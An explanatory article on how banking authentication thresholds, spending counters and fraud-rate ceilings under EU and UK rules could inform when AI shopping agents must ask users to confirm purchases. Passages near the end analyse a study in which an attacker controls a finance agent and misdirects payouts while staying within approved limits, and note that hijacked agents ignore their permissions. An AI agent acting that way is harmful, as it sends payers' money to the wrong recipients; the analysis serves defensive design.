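# Payment authentication thresholds as a model for AI agent spending confirmations

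## Approving a payment and approving a purchase

Payment authentication thresholds are amounts below which a bank or other payment firm may let an electronic payment through without first checking that the payer is the account holder. For example, a shopper can tap a card to pay for a coffee but needs a PIN for a larger bill. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets several thresholds for the EU, and the UK kept the text when it left the EU.

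Since 2025, card networks and technology companies have been building payment schemes for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person with little supervision. Someone has to decide the amount at which an agent must stop and ask its user. Banking rules seem to offer a precedent, since they already use numerical thresholds to decide when to interrupt a payer. How well they apply to agents depends on what the bank is checking when it interrupts.

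### One card payment, from buyer to issuer

Suppose a buyer orders shoes from an online shop and pays by card. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review into the supply of card-acquiring services* (2021), a British study of the card industry, describes how the payment is processed. Software called a payment gateway captures the card details at the shop's checkout and sends them to the acquirer, the bank or firm that handles card payments for the merchant. The acquirer sends a request through the card network, usually Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank or firm that gave the buyer the card. The issuer approves or declines the request, and its answer returns by the same route. The acquirer later collects the money from the issuer, less fees, and the merchant usually receives it one to several days after the sale.

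Nearly everyone on this route can stop the payment. The buyer can close the page. The merchant can turn down the order or let its gateway screen for fraud. Lloyds Bank's *How online payments work* advises shops to choose a gateway that does this well, because fraudsters regularly target shopping sites. An acquirer mostly exercises control earlier, by deciding which merchants to take on and which to drop. The network can decline a payment before it reaches the issuer, according to the American bank Chase. The issuer makes the final decision, and its checks include whether the account holds enough money and whether anyone has reported the card lost or stolen, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. The buyer can still dispute the charge with the issuer afterwards, for instance because the goods never came.

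None of these parties checks whether the shoes are the ones the buyer wanted. They have had little reason to, because the person paying had just picked them. When an agent does the shopping, the person paying no longer picks the shoes. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* treats the agent as a fourth actor in a system that usually divides responsibility among the consumer, the payment provider and the merchant.

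### Authentication, authorisation and confirmation

Three words need fixed meanings here, since everyday use runs them together.

Authentication is checking that the person behind a payment is the account holder. Authorisation is the account holder's consent to a payment, or to a defined set of payments. Confirmation is the user's explicit yes to one particular purchase that an agent proposes. (The card industry also says "authorisation" for the issuer's yes or no. That is a separate matter, and "issuer approval" is a clearer name for it.)

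European rules treat approving a payment as good evidence of approving the purchase. The opening recital of the European Commission's regulation says that authentication should ensure that the payer is "the legitimate user and therefore is giving consent" to the transfer. Inferring consent from identity is reasonable for a person at a checkout, because someone who types in their own code to pay €199 for shoes has almost certainly agreed to buy them at that price.

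Once an agent does the buying, neither a confirmation nor a sound identity check is enough to show that the owner approved the purchase. If a thief picks up an unlocked phone and taps yes to a purchase proposed by the owner's shopping agent, the software records a confirmation even though the owner authorised nothing. If the owner logs in properly and asks for running shoes in size 42, but the agent orders size 24, the identity check is sound even though the owner never approved that order.

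Who bears the loss in the second case is unsettled. The law firm Taylor Wessing reads the EU's current payments directive, PSD2, as generally treating such a purchase as unauthorised, because it falls outside the criteria the customer set. On that reading, the payment provider that enabled the agent would generally have to cover the loss. This is one law firm's interpretation of a directive that does not mention AI. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons, another law firm, says the core issue is determining when an agent's payment exceeds the payer's authority. In the UK, HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) asked whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability need updating for agents. Firms had until 6 October 2026 to respond, according to Linklaters.

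Evidence is also a problem, because a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a bankers' conference. In the same report, a New York enforcement attorney argues that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Whoever bears the loss, someone will first have to show what the instructions were.

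A third case is harder than either of these. The agent buys running shoes in size 42, within the price it was given, but in a shade of orange the owner would never wear. The agent has met every condition, and the payment was authenticated and, on most readings, authorised. Only a confirmation with a picture of the shoes would have let the owner catch the problem.

### What the bank's check consists of

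The EU and UK form of authentication is strong customer authentication, or SCA. The legal definition, which the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright quotes in full, requires two or more elements out of three categories:

- knowledge, something only the user knows, such as a PIN or password;
- possession, something only the user has, such as a particular phone or card;
- inherence, something the user is, such as a fingerprint or a face.

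The elements must be independent, so that a breach of one does not compromise the others. This is harder on a phone, where the payer may use the same device to order and approve the payment, and the European Commission asks for specific safeguards in that case. SCA applies when a payer accesses an account online, starts an electronic payment, or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud. For online card payments, the check usually runs over 3-D Secure, a messaging protocol between the shop's side and the card issuer. The elements all serve to establish who is present. For any remote payment, the check must also be linked to a specific amount and payee, which is the closest SCA comes to checking what is being bought.

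The regulation's recitals give several reasons, not all of them about risk, for exempting some payments from the full check. Some payments pose little danger, such as a transfer between two accounts that one person holds at the same bank. A recurring payment to the same payee has already passed a full check when the payer set it up. At toll gates, a full check could cause queues and even accidents. For small purchases, the Commission weighs security against ease of use. It wants the limits set more cautiously online than in shops because it considers the risk slightly higher when the buyer is not physically present. A further exemption covers remote payments that the provider's own analysis scores as low-risk.

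HM Treasury cites a review which found that the SCA standards reduced fraud but also burdened customers. The government has committed to start revoking the regulations behind SCA so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, can replace them with rules based on outcomes.

Two features of these exemptions matter for agents. First, the payment provider decides whether to use an exemption or insist on the full check, regardless of what the payer wants. Second, an exemption waives the identity check but not the need for consent. When a bank lets a small payment through unchecked, it has judged that fraud on such payments will be tolerable, but it has not assessed whether the payer wanted the goods.

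### Asking and refusing

Agent schemes use two kinds of limit, and people often call both "the spending limit". A confirmation threshold is the amount above which the agent must ask its user before buying, which gives the user a chance to object. A spending cap is the amount above which the payment is refused unless the user gives new authority, which limits the loss. *Know Your Agent* (2026), Loosemore's briefing for public services and established businesses, lists a spending cap and a fresh "are you sure?" as separate controls.

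A household agent might buy groceries for €28, shoes for €199 and a flight for €480 in one week. The limits in the table below are invented, and each row shows what one setting would do.

| Limits | Groceries, €28 | Shoes, €199 | Flight, €480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of €100, no cap | Bought | Agent asks | Agent asks |
| Cap of €300, no threshold | Bought | Bought | Refused |
| Threshold of €100, cap of €300 | Bought | Agent asks | Refused until the user raises the cap |
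| Cap of €100 that a confirmation lifts | Bought | Held for a yes | Held for a yes |

The first and last rows have the same effect. A threshold and a cap work the same way when the user's approval of the purchase also counts as the new authority that the cap requires. Visa's *The rise of Agentic Commerce* (2025) outlines such an arrangement. The agent completes payments within preset limits by itself, and the customer must confirm anything above them. Visa's example limits are £30 per transaction, £100 a day and five transactions per run. The European Commission's exemption for small remote payments uses the same three numbers, with the amounts in euros and different counting rules.

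A confirmation threshold also works as a spending cap when nobody answers. If the agent asks at three in the morning whether to buy a flight and the fare expires at four with no reply, the user loses the fare, just as they would have under a cap.

One approval can be given without the other when different parties control them. In the third row, the user can approve the flight but the payment will still fail, because the limit is set on the card or wallet and has to be changed there. Visa notes that some controls may be in the agent's own software while others are attached to the payment credential, such as a single-use virtual card with its own limit. This separation can be an advantage, because a threshold in the agent's software works only if the agent stops and asks, while a limit on the card applies even if the agent has misread its instructions or an attacker has taken it over. Loosemore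 similarly argues that a service needs its own limits because a hijacked agent will not keep to its permission.

### With the user at the checkout, and without

An agent can buy while its user is present or away. When the user is present, the agent finds the product and fills the basket, and the user reviews and approves it. Visa calls this stage "AI Initiates" and has the user confirm each payment. Very little changes for the bank, since the user is there to pass an SCA check and can review the purchase at the same time.

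In the second arrangement, the user sets conditions in advance, and no one confirms the individual payments. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* gives the example of an agent told to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order, or to book the cheapest journey that fits a set of preferences. The agent interprets these standing aims and acts on them, possibly many times.

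Under PSD2, a customer can consent in advance to a series of payments. Taylor Wessing thinks a contract could extend this to an agent's purchases, provided that the consent stays within the criteria in the user's prompt. SCA is harder to satisfy because its methods are tied to a person, who is no longer present when the agent pays.

One apparent way round this is to class the purchase as a merchant-initiated transaction, a payment that the merchant triggers under a standing agreement with the customer. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation closes this route, because a customer who tells an agent "buy me this" has triggered the payment. The customer must also give the mandate to the merchant, whereas a customer using an agent typically gives it to the agent. A standing mandate given directly to the merchant would remain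 possible, with SCA at the start if the customer sets it up remotely with the payment provider involved. This is one practitioner's reading of a text that is not yet law. The Council of the EU adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, but the Parliament still has to vote (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026).

If the reading is right, a user who leaves purchases to an agent would be involved more often than the schemes provide for. The user would have to return and prove their identity for any purchase that falls outside every exemption, whether or not they had asked to be consulted. The bank's threshold would then unintentionally act as a confirmation threshold, although the amount was chosen with fraud in mind.

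The household's week is plausible. Meta said in October 2026 that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent so far and that purchases averaged over $200 (reported in Birch, 2026, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*). An average reveals little about how purchase amounts vary, but this one suggests that people are delegating more than small purchases such as milk.

Several parties could decide whether the groceries, the shoes or the flight should require the user's confirmation. The user could decide by setting conditions, but the agent's maker decides in practice whenever the user keeps the default. A network or an issuer can impose its own cap, and a regulator can require a check whatever the others prefer. In the banking model, the regulator sets the ceilings and the payment provider chooses whether to use them. That division makes sense for fraud, which providers can measure across millions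 of payments, but a bank cannot measure whether a particular household wanted the shoes.

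## Ceilings on small payments and limits on how fast they add up

Only the €28 of groceries, among the household's three purchases that week, is small enough for the EU's exemption for low-value online payments. Article 16 of the European Commission's regulation lets a payment provider skip SCA on a remote payment of up to €30. The provider must apply SCA to the shoes and the flight unless it finds another exemption, such as transaction risk analysis (TRA), which covers payments the provider scores as low-risk.

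The exemption also depends on a running tally of the payer's previous remote payments since the last SCA. The provider can track either their total value, which may not exceed €100, or their number, which may not exceed five in a row. Once the tally is over the limit, the next payment needs SCA, and the tally then resets to zero. The FCA's *Article 16 Low-value transactions* gives the UK limits as £25 per payment, £85 in total and five payments in a row.

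The article joins the ceiling to the sum counter with "and", then adds the payment counter with "or". Read literally, it could exempt a payment of any size that comes early enough in a run of five. UK guidance in the FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) rules out this reading. Under that guidance, the £25 ceiling always applies, and the provider adds one of the two counters.

### From €10 to €30

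The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafted the standards, first proposed a ceiling of €10. In a London speech in 2017, its chairman, Andrea Enria, announced that the figure would rise to €30. Finextra's *EBA to relax controversial PSD2 authentication rules* attributes the change to many complaints from the payments industry. Firms had warned that checking every payment above €10 would increase declined payments and abandoned purchases. The EBA's consultations had drawn a record 224 responses, which raised 300 distinct concerns by its count. Enria also used the speech to announce the TRA exemption and another for unattended terminals such as parking meters.

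The reported case for tripling the ceiling was about lost sales. Finextra's account of the speech includes no fraud estimates for €10, €30 or €50 that would show €30 to be the right amount. The ceiling looks like a compromise between security and convenience, and the regulation's recitals present it in roughly that way. Visa's example limits for agents also use the figure 30, but nothing in the ceiling's history suggests that a person would want an agent to ask for confirmation at that amount.

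### How much can pass before a check

The regulation compares each limit with the payer's previous payments and does not count the current one. If a payer has made unchecked payments of €30, €30, €30 and €10, the total is exactly €100, which does not exceed the limit, so another €30 can go through and bring the total to €130. Under the five-payment limit, a sixth payment can go through because only five came before it, so six unchecked payments of €30 can total €180.

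With a ceiling of c per payment, a payer can spend at most S + c without authentication under a sum limit of S, and at most (N + 1) × c under a limit of N payments. The table applies this literal reading to the online limits and to the limits for contactless payments in shops, which have the same structure.

| Exemption | Ceiling | Sum limit | Most unchecked, counting money | Most unchecked, counting five payments |
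|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, small online payments | €30 | €100 | €130 | €180 |
| UK, small online payments | £25 | £85 | £110 | £150 |
| EU, contactless | €50 | €150 | €200 | €300 |
| UK, contactless until March 2026 | £100 | £300 | £400 | £600 |

The EBA's published answers do not confirm these totals, and one points to a lower figure. Redsys, a Spanish payment processor, asked how providers should apply the two counters. The EBA replied that a provider should preferably choose one from the start, because switching could confuse consumers. A provider that chooses payment by payment must watch both counters and apply SCA as soon as either limit "is reached". Five payments reach a limit of five, so on this wording the sixth needs SCA, and the maximum under the payment counter falls from €180 to €150.

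The same wording barely changes the sum counter. A tally of €99.99 has not reached €100, so one more payment of €30 can bring the total to €129.99. The total stays within €100 only if the provider adds the current payment before comparing, which the answer does not require. The answer also applies only to providers that switch between counters. The literal maximums of €130 and €180 therefore remain arguable, though a cautious bank would stop at €100 and €150. Any bank may ask for SCA earlier if it suspects fraud.

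The EBA said in a separate answer that the tally needs to include only low-value remote payments that the payer successfully initiated, although a provider may count failed ones too. If the tally covers only low-value payments, a €200 payment that skipped SCA under TRA would not add to it. A payer could then spend well over €130 between checks through several exemptions.

How often the household's grocery orders trigger a check depends on the counter. If an agent places a €28 order every week and there is no other activity on the account, the sum counter allows four orders without SCA, totalling €112, and the fifth needs SCA. The payment counter allows six, totalling €168. If the owner passes SCA for another online purchase in the third week, the counter resets to zero. The counter limits only spending between checks, so the agent may spend much more than that in a month.

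### Contactless limits and the UK's decision to drop them

Article 11 exempts contactless payments in shops, so it doesn't apply to an agent that buys online. But the UK's recent decision to abandon its fixed contactless limits produced evidence about what such limits do.

Contactless cards arrived in the UK in 2007. According to the FCA's *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025), the industry typically set the limit for one payment at £30 until April 2020, although the regulation allowed €50, then about £45. The FCA last set the regulatory limits in 2021, at £100 for a single payment and either £300 in total or five payments between checks. Most banks adopted the regulatory maximum. The FCA's *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits* cites Barclays' finding that almost 95% of eligible in-store card payments were contactless in 2024.

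Losses have been small relative to that use. Fraudulent contactless spending came to £41.5 million in 2023, up 19% from 2022, out of £708.7 million of unauthorised payment fraud. The FCA's *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025) puts contactless fraud at about 1.3p for every £100 spent, against 6p for unauthorised fraud as a whole. These rates come from a system that already had limits, so they cannot show how much fraud there would be without limits.

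UK providers have been able to set their own contactless limits since 19 March 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The new exemption specifies no amounts and lets a provider exempt any contactless payment it has reasonably identified as low-risk. Providers can still use a ceiling and a running counter to judge risk, and the FCA considers limits a clear and effective way to do so, partly because customers understand them. A significant rise in a provider's fraud rate may indicate that it is exempting too much. The reform did not change Article 16, so a British agent shopping online is still subject to the fixed £25 ceiling.

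The FCA modelled how much fraud could rise if every provider moved to limits of £150 for one payment and £450 in total, and firms and fraudsters behaved as they did in 2021. Payment Expert (2025) reports that, on those deliberately conservative assumptions, fraud could rise by up to £31.3 million a year over three years, or 131%. That percentage implies a starting level of about £24 million a year, well below the £41.5 million recorded for 2023, so the two figures must rest on different baselines. The FCA did not expect the scenario to happen soon, because banks had told it they would mostly keep their existing limits.

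Of the 155 public submissions to the final consultation, 84% opposed the idea, many out of concern about fraud. The FCA replied that most objections assumed banks would raise or remove their limits. It also argued that banks have a financial reason to be careful, since they must generally refund unauthorised payments. This argument depends on the firm that sets the limit also paying for the fraud, so it doesn't apply in the same way to an agent's maker while it remains unsettled who bears the loss from an unwanted purchase.

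UK Finance, the banks' trade body, told the FCA that £100 remained appropriate for a single payment and that a higher limit would bring little economic benefit while encouraging card theft. But there was broad support among its members for removing the cumulative limits from the regulation. A customer can see whether a bill is above £100, but few people know how much they have tapped since they last entered a PIN, so PIN requests triggered by the cumulative limits seem random.

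Many members of the public also wanted to set their own limits. Most major high street banks already let customers do this, but industry feedback to the FCA suggests that fewer than 1% of those who could change their limit do so. Under the new guidance, providers should consider offering the option and tell customers when they have it. If agent users behave similarly, nearly all of them will keep the default limit.

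Some other countries never set contactless limits by regulation. According to the FCA, the United States and Singapore leave them to financial institutions, while Canada's industry uses a limit of C$250.

### India's limit on recurring charges

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, requires a full check when a customer registers a card for recurring charges, and a fresh check for any later charge above a set limit. The limit was ₹2,000 in 2019 and ₹5,000 from 2021. In June 2022 the bank raised it to ₹15,000, about €180 at the time. In December 2023 it raised the limit to ₹100,000 for mutual fund subscriptions, insurance premiums and credit card bills.

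The EU's exemption for recurring payments has no such ceiling. Under Article 14 of the European Commission's regulation, the payer completes SCA when setting up a series of payments, and later payments are exempt if the amount and payee stay the same. A €200 monthly gym fee can therefore continue indefinitely without further SCA, while an electricity bill that changes every month does not qualify for this exemption. India's rule allows amounts to change as long as they stay below the ceiling.

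India also requires the issuer to notify the customer at least 24 hours before a charge so that the customer can opt out. This is weaker than a confirmation because the payment goes ahead if the customer does nothing, but it lets the customer stop a particular purchase before the money leaves, which no SCA exemption does.

### Limits on payments within a set time

A velocity limit caps the number or total value of payments in a set period. An issuer might allow a card ten payments an hour, or €500 a day. It can also apply the limit to certain kinds of shop, because card networks give each merchant a four-digit category code, such as 5411 for grocery stores. A household could then give its agent €150 a week for groceries and nothing for electronics. However, the code identifies the type of shop rather than the items bought, so a €150 gift card from a supermarket may count as groceries.

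How much an agent can spend in a short time depends on how the limit's window is measured. A fixed window restarts at a set time, such as midnight. With a limit of €100 a day, an agent could spend €100 at 23:50 and another €100 at 00:10. A rolling window covers the 24 hours before each new payment, so the bank would refuse the second €100 until 24 hours after the first. Any 24-hour period overlaps at most two calendar days, so a fixed daily limit can allow up to twice its nominal amount in 24 hours, while a rolling one cannot. The fixed window is simpler to run because the bank needs to store only a total and a date. For a rolling window, it must store the time and amount of every recent payment.

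Velocity limits cap the rate of spending, so neither kind of window prevents slow overspending. At €100 a day, an agent that has misunderstood its instructions can spend €3,000 in thirty days without breaking the limit. The counters in Articles 11 and 16 cap the amount spent between checks, and time does not reset them. A thief who spends €20 a week on a stolen card will still reach the €100 cumulative limit unless the owner passes a check in the meantime.

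Velocity limits can also count failed payments. Criminals who buy stolen card numbers often test them with many small purchases, most of which the issuer declines. A counter that includes only successful payments barely rises during such a test, but a limit on attempts per minute would stop the test quickly.

### Splitting a large payment into small ones

If Article 16 had its €30 ceiling but no counter, a thief with someone's card details could take €480 in sixteen payments of €30 without a check. With the sum counter, the fifth payment needs SCA because the first four total €120. With the payment counter, read literally, the seventh payment needs SCA, after the thief has taken €180. Either counter therefore limits how much the thief can gain by splitting a large sum into small payments.

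An agent may split a purchase without trying to avoid a confirmation. If it is looking for the lowest prices, it might buy €199 of items from seven shops, spending less than €30 at each. A threshold of €100 per purchase would not trigger a confirmation for any of these purchases. A user who wants to be asked about €100 of spending, however the agent divides it, needs a threshold on the running total.

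A running total can include only the payments that whoever keeps it can see. The shop sees one payment, while the issuer can see every payment on its own card but none on a card from another bank. Even a single bank may keep several totals for one account. When asked whether contactless counters could run separately for each device, the EBA answered that a plastic card and its digital version on a phone each have their own. Each can therefore run up its own unchecked total, although phone wallets usually check the owner's face, fingerprint or PIN anyway. The answer covers only contactless payments. Article 16 counts payments "initiated by the payer", which seems to include all of that person's devices.

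The questioner had a good argument for separate tallies. If one tally covered the whole account, a check on any device would reset it. If someone lost a card without noticing and kept using their phone, checks on the phone would keep resetting the tally for whoever had found the card.

The same problem arises when an owner and an agent share a tally. When the owner passes SCA to buy a train ticket, the tally resets to zero, even though the owner has not looked at anything the agent bought. The check is some evidence that the account holder still controls the account, but it does not show that the owner wanted the agent's purchases. A tally meant to prompt confirmations would have to run separately for the agent and reset only when the owner had reviewed the agent's spending.

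### Counting money or counting payments

Counting money looks safer than counting payments under Article 16 only because of the limits chosen. The literal maximum is €130 with the sum counter and €180 with the payment counter, but a limit of three payments would have lowered the second figure to €120.

*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which counting payments is the safer choice. A finance agent has to make four payouts, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer will be away, so they approve an original recipient and one alternative for each payout in advance. The agent may switch only one payout to its alternative recipient. The business later decides to change the recipient of the 12-unit payout. The payouts are due before the payment service can verify that decision, and an attacker has taken over the agent.

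The payer could limit the corrections by amount or by number. An amount cap must be at least 12 units so that the agent can correct the largest payout. But three corrections of 4 units also add up to 12, so the attacker can redirect all three small payouts and send the large one to its old recipient, which puts every unit in the wrong place. If the limit is one correction, the attacker can redirect only one small payout.

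| | 12 units | 4 units | 4 units | 4 units | Total sent wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the payer wants | Alternative | Original | Original | Original | 0 |
| Worst case, corrections capped at 12 units | Original | Alternative | Alternative | Alternative | 24 |
| Worst case, one correction allowed | Original | Alternative | Original | Original | 16 |

No rule can bring the total below 16 without blocking a plan that the payer approved. In the last row, the attacker carries out one of the approved plans, the one that corrects the second payout. The payment service cannot tell that the business chose a different one. Each transfer has a valid signature, an approved recipient and the right amount, so each would pass an identity check.

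The same reasoning applies in general. Suppose the payer allows q corrections, none of which changes an amount. An amount cap must be large enough for the q largest payouts, which the attacker can misdirect by sending them to their old recipients. The attacker can then wrongly correct as many of the remaining payouts as fit under the cap, whereas a limit on the number of corrections stops the attacker at q of those. The limit on number therefore protects the payer better when many small payouts fit under a cap sized for a few large ones. The two limits give the same result if all the payouts are equal or if the payer allows corrections to at least half of them.

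The saving in the example, 8 units out of 24, is the largest possible for four payouts and one correction. Zheng and colleagues found smaller savings with less convenient amounts. They grouped 356,613 amounts from AMLSim, IBM's set of simulated transactions, into batches of 16, 32 and 64 payments, with a quarter of the payments open to correction. Limiting the number of corrections reduced the worst-case wrong total by 16.2% to 16.9% compared with the tightest amount cap. On 1,980 amounts from a set of controlled payment scenarios, the reduction was 10.1% to 12.5%.

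The reduction fell to 2.6% when they allowed only one correction per batch of 32 AMLSim payments, and to 1.3% with batches of 64. It was 2.7% when they kept the scenarios' original payment sequences without regrouping the amounts. All the recipients and permitted corrections were invented, and they widened the range of settings after early results showed small gains. Counting corrections has an advantage mathematically, but the size of that advantage in actual business payments is unknown.

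The proof also has demanding assumptions. It assumes that the attacker controls the agent but cannot forge the payer's signature or tamper with the counter. All the payments must pass through one trusted system that keeps a shared tally, and the payer must have listed every acceptable alternative in advance. The analysis does not estimate how often an attack would happen. It adds up the money sent to the wrong recipients before any refund or recovery.

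A user can sometimes set both kinds of limit. AP2, a protocol for agent payments, already supports a total budget together with a maximum number of payments. In the four-payout example, adding the 12-unit cap to the one-correction limit changes nothing, because 16 is already the minimum. But under Article 16, a bank that applied both counters would limit the literal maximum to €130 rather than €180.

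Waiting for verification helps more than either limit if the deadline allows it. In a calculation by Zheng and colleagues with eight payments and two permitted corrections, the two limits performed equally well whenever four or fewer payments had to go out before the service could verify the plan. If every payment could wait, the wrong total was zero. An agent buying shoes for a household can usually wait an hour for an answer, but a payroll agent with a five o'clock bank cut-off may not be able to.

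## Letting measured fraud set the amount

The €30 ceiling on small online payments is the same for every bank, regardless of its fraud rate. Under the TRA exemption, by contrast, a provider's recent fraud rate determines whether it can skip SCA on low-risk remote payments of up to €100, €250 or €500. Of the household's three purchases, the €199 shoes need a ceiling of at least €250, and the €480 flight needs the €500 ceiling.

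### From a fraud rate to a ceiling

Under Article 19 of the European Commission's regulation, a provider calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of its unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments over 90 days by the value of all its remote payments of the same type. It calculates one rate for cards and another for credit transfers, in which the payer's bank sends money directly to another account. The fraud total and the overall total both include payments that passed SCA and those that skipped it under an exemption. The provider may not subtract money it later recovered.

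Suppose a bank's customers make €800 million of remote card payments in 90 days, and €400,000 of that is fraud, a rate of 0.05%. The regulation's annex allows a €250 ceiling for card fraud rates up to 0.06%, so the bank may exempt the shoes but not the flight. A bank with a rate of 0.2% could not use the TRA exemption for any amount and would have to rely on other exemptions.

| Ceiling per payment | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers | Rate × ceiling, cards | Rate × ceiling, credit transfers |
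|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% | €0.13 | €0.015 |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% | €0.15 | €0.025 |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% | €0.05 | €0.025 |

Fraud often comes to light weeks after the payment. According to Vixio's *EBA's Latest Q&As Offer Increased Clarity On PSD2 Implementation*, the EBA has clarified that a fraudulent payment is counted by the date it was made, not the date the provider classified it as fraud. A quarter's fraud rate can therefore keep rising after the quarter ends, as customers read their statements and complain.

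Both the issuer and the acquirer can use the exemption, which raises the question of whose fraud record counts. One submitter to the EBA argued that each provider may rely on its own rate, because an issuer cannot be expected to know the acquirer's. Another asked the EBA to count a fraud only against the provider that applied the exemption, arguing that otherwise an issuer's decision could raise the fraud rate of an acquirer that had no control over it.

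### Checking the individual payment

A good record is not enough to exempt a particular payment. The provider must also analyse the payment in real time and find none of these warning signs:

- abnormal spending or behaviour by the payer;
- unusual information about the payer's device or software;
- malware in any session of the authentication procedure;
- a known fraud scenario;
- an abnormal location for the payer;
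- a high-risk location for the payee.

The provider must combine several factors, including the payer's past spending and the locations of payer and payee, into a risk score for each payment. Even at a bank with a very low fraud rate, a €40 order at midnight from a new phone in another country could score as too risky, while a €240 order from the payer's usual laptop could pass.

A shopping agent could trigger several of these warnings without any fraud, because it may run on a server far from its owner's home, use unfamiliar software and buy while the owner is asleep. Until the bank can recognise the agent, it has reason to ask for SCA. Once the bank recognises the agent, the same payments may look entirely normal, even if the agent has misread a shoe size and bought the wrong shoes, because the warnings are signs of impersonation and stolen access.

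### Losing the exemption and regaining it

A provider must tell its regulator immediately when its fraud rate exceeds the limit for a ceiling it uses, and describe how it will bring the rate down. It may keep using that ceiling at first, but must stop if the rate is too high for two consecutive quarters.

The loss applies only to that ceiling. A bank whose card fraud rate rises from 0.05% to 0.08% and stays there loses the €250 ceiling but can still exempt payments up to €100. It can use the €250 ceiling again after one quarter at or below 0.06%, but it must first notify the regulator and provide evidence of the lower rate.

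A provider loses a ceiling after its fraud rate exceeds the limit for two quarters in a row, and regains it after one quarter within the limit. Read literally, the rule would let a provider keep the €100 ceiling with card fraud rates that alternate between 0.20% and 0.12%. If it handled equal amounts each quarter, its average rate would be 0.16%, above the 0.13% limit. The delay keeps a provider from losing its exemption over one unusual attack, but it also lets a provider keep the exemption when its fraud rate is often too high.

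Providers calculate their own fraud rates, but an audit must assess whether the figures are complete and accurate, and regulators can demand the figures and the method behind them. Providers must also record fraud separately for payments with SCA and for payments under each exemption, so a regulator can see whether one exemption accounts for most of the fraud.

### How much fraud the table tolerates

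Multiplying each fraud rate by its ceiling gives the expected fraud on a payment at that ceiling, a rough measure of tolerated loss. For cards, the result is 13 cents at €100, 15 cents at €250 and 5 cents at €500. The first two are close enough to suggest that the ceiling rises in proportion as the permitted fraud rate falls. The €500 ceiling breaks this pattern because it is double the €250 ceiling, but its permitted fraud rate is only a sixth as high. A constant tolerance of 13 cents would have allowed a rate of 0.026% at €500.

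The figures for credit transfers are much lower, between 1.5 and 2.5 cents. The difference probably reflects how much fraud each payment method already had, since it is hard to see why a 13-cent loss to card fraud would be acceptable but a 3-cent loss to transfer fraud would not. A 2017 blog post on Finextra estimated the British fraud rate for remote card payments, excluding mail and telephone orders, at around 0.12% in 2015. The average British provider would therefore have narrowly qualified for the €100 ceiling.

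These sums hold only if payments at the ceiling are as prone to fraud as the provider's average payment, and they may not be. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the EBA and the European Central Bank, fraud made up 0.091% of remote card payments by value in 2024 but 0.068% by number. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that the average fraudulent payment was about a third larger than the average payment. Larger payments seem to attract more fraud, so the true expected loss at a ceiling may be above the figure in the table. However, the real-time check lowers the expected loss by removing payments that look suspicious.

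Averaging over all remote payments can also hide high fraud among the exempt ones. Suppose a bank applies SCA to 70% of its remote card payments by value, with a fraud rate of 0.02%, and exempts the other 30%, with a rate of 0.15%. Its overall rate is 0.7 × 0.02% + 0.3 × 0.15% = 0.059%, which is just low enough for the €250 ceiling. But at the exempt payments' rate of 0.15%, the expected loss on a €250 payment is about 38 cents, two and a half times the 15 cents in the table.

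Fraud rates give a sense of how demanding the limits are. The rate for online card payments within France was 0.066% in 2025, according to the annual report of the French observatory for payment security (OSMP, *Rapport annuel 2025*, 2026). At that rate, an average French provider would narrowly fail to qualify for the €250 ceiling. It might qualify under the regulation's formula, which excludes merchant-initiated payments, where fraud is above average.

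Credit transfers, at the other extreme, had a fraud rate of about 0.001% across the European Economic Area (EEA) in 2024, well below the 0.005% required for a €500 ceiling. Yet providers rarely used TRA for them. The EBA and ECB suggest that providers may be putting security ahead of convenience. Providers with low enough fraud rates can use a higher threshold, but they do not have to.

### Step-up through 3-D Secure

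With step-up, the buyer's bank decides payment by payment whether to interrupt the buyer. For online card payments, it usually does this through 3-D Secure. When a person checks out with the €199 shoes, the shop's software sends the buyer's bank a message through the card network before requesting the money. The message contains the card number, the amount, the shop's identity and details of the buyer's browser or phone. It can also include the delivery address, an email address and how long the buyer has had an account with the shop.

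The issuer's software scores this information. If the risk looks low, the issuer can accept the payment as genuine without contacting the buyer, who sees at most a brief pause. The industry calls this the frictionless flow. It does not count as SCA because the buyer has not supplied two factors, so a European payment that takes this path needs an exemption such as TRA.

If the risk looks too high, or no exemption applies, the issuer requires a challenge. Typically, the buyer's banking app shows the shop's name and the amount and asks for a fingerprint or a code. The shop then sends the result with the payment request, and the issuer decides as usual whether to approve the payment.

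In North America, which has no equivalent of the SCA requirement, 60% of 3-D Secure checks took the frictionless path from January to July 2024, according to Ravelin's *Global Payments Report 2026*. Buyers passed 84% of the challenges they received. The other 16% would include thieves who could not pass and genuine customers who gave up, so the failure rate alone does not show how much fraud the challenges prevented. Ravelin sells fraud prevention, and its figures may not represent the whole market.

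A shop can ask for a challenge or ask the issuer to avoid one, but only the issuer or the acquirer can grant an exemption. An acquirer can also send an exempt payment straight to the issuer without using 3-D Secure, which gives the issuer less information to judge it by. If the issuer wants SCA anyway, it declines the payment and uses a code to tell the shop to try again with a challenge. Finextra's 2017 post anticipated these declines and expressed hope that they would be rare, because the customer sees a payment fail before being asked to authenticate.

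The party that lets a payment skip the check generally pays if it turns out to be fraud:

| How the fraudulent payment went through | Who normally bears the loss first |
|---|---|
| Someone passed a challenge | Issuer |
| Issuer applied an exemption | Issuer |
| Acquirer applied an exemption | Acquirer, which may recover the money from the shop by contract |
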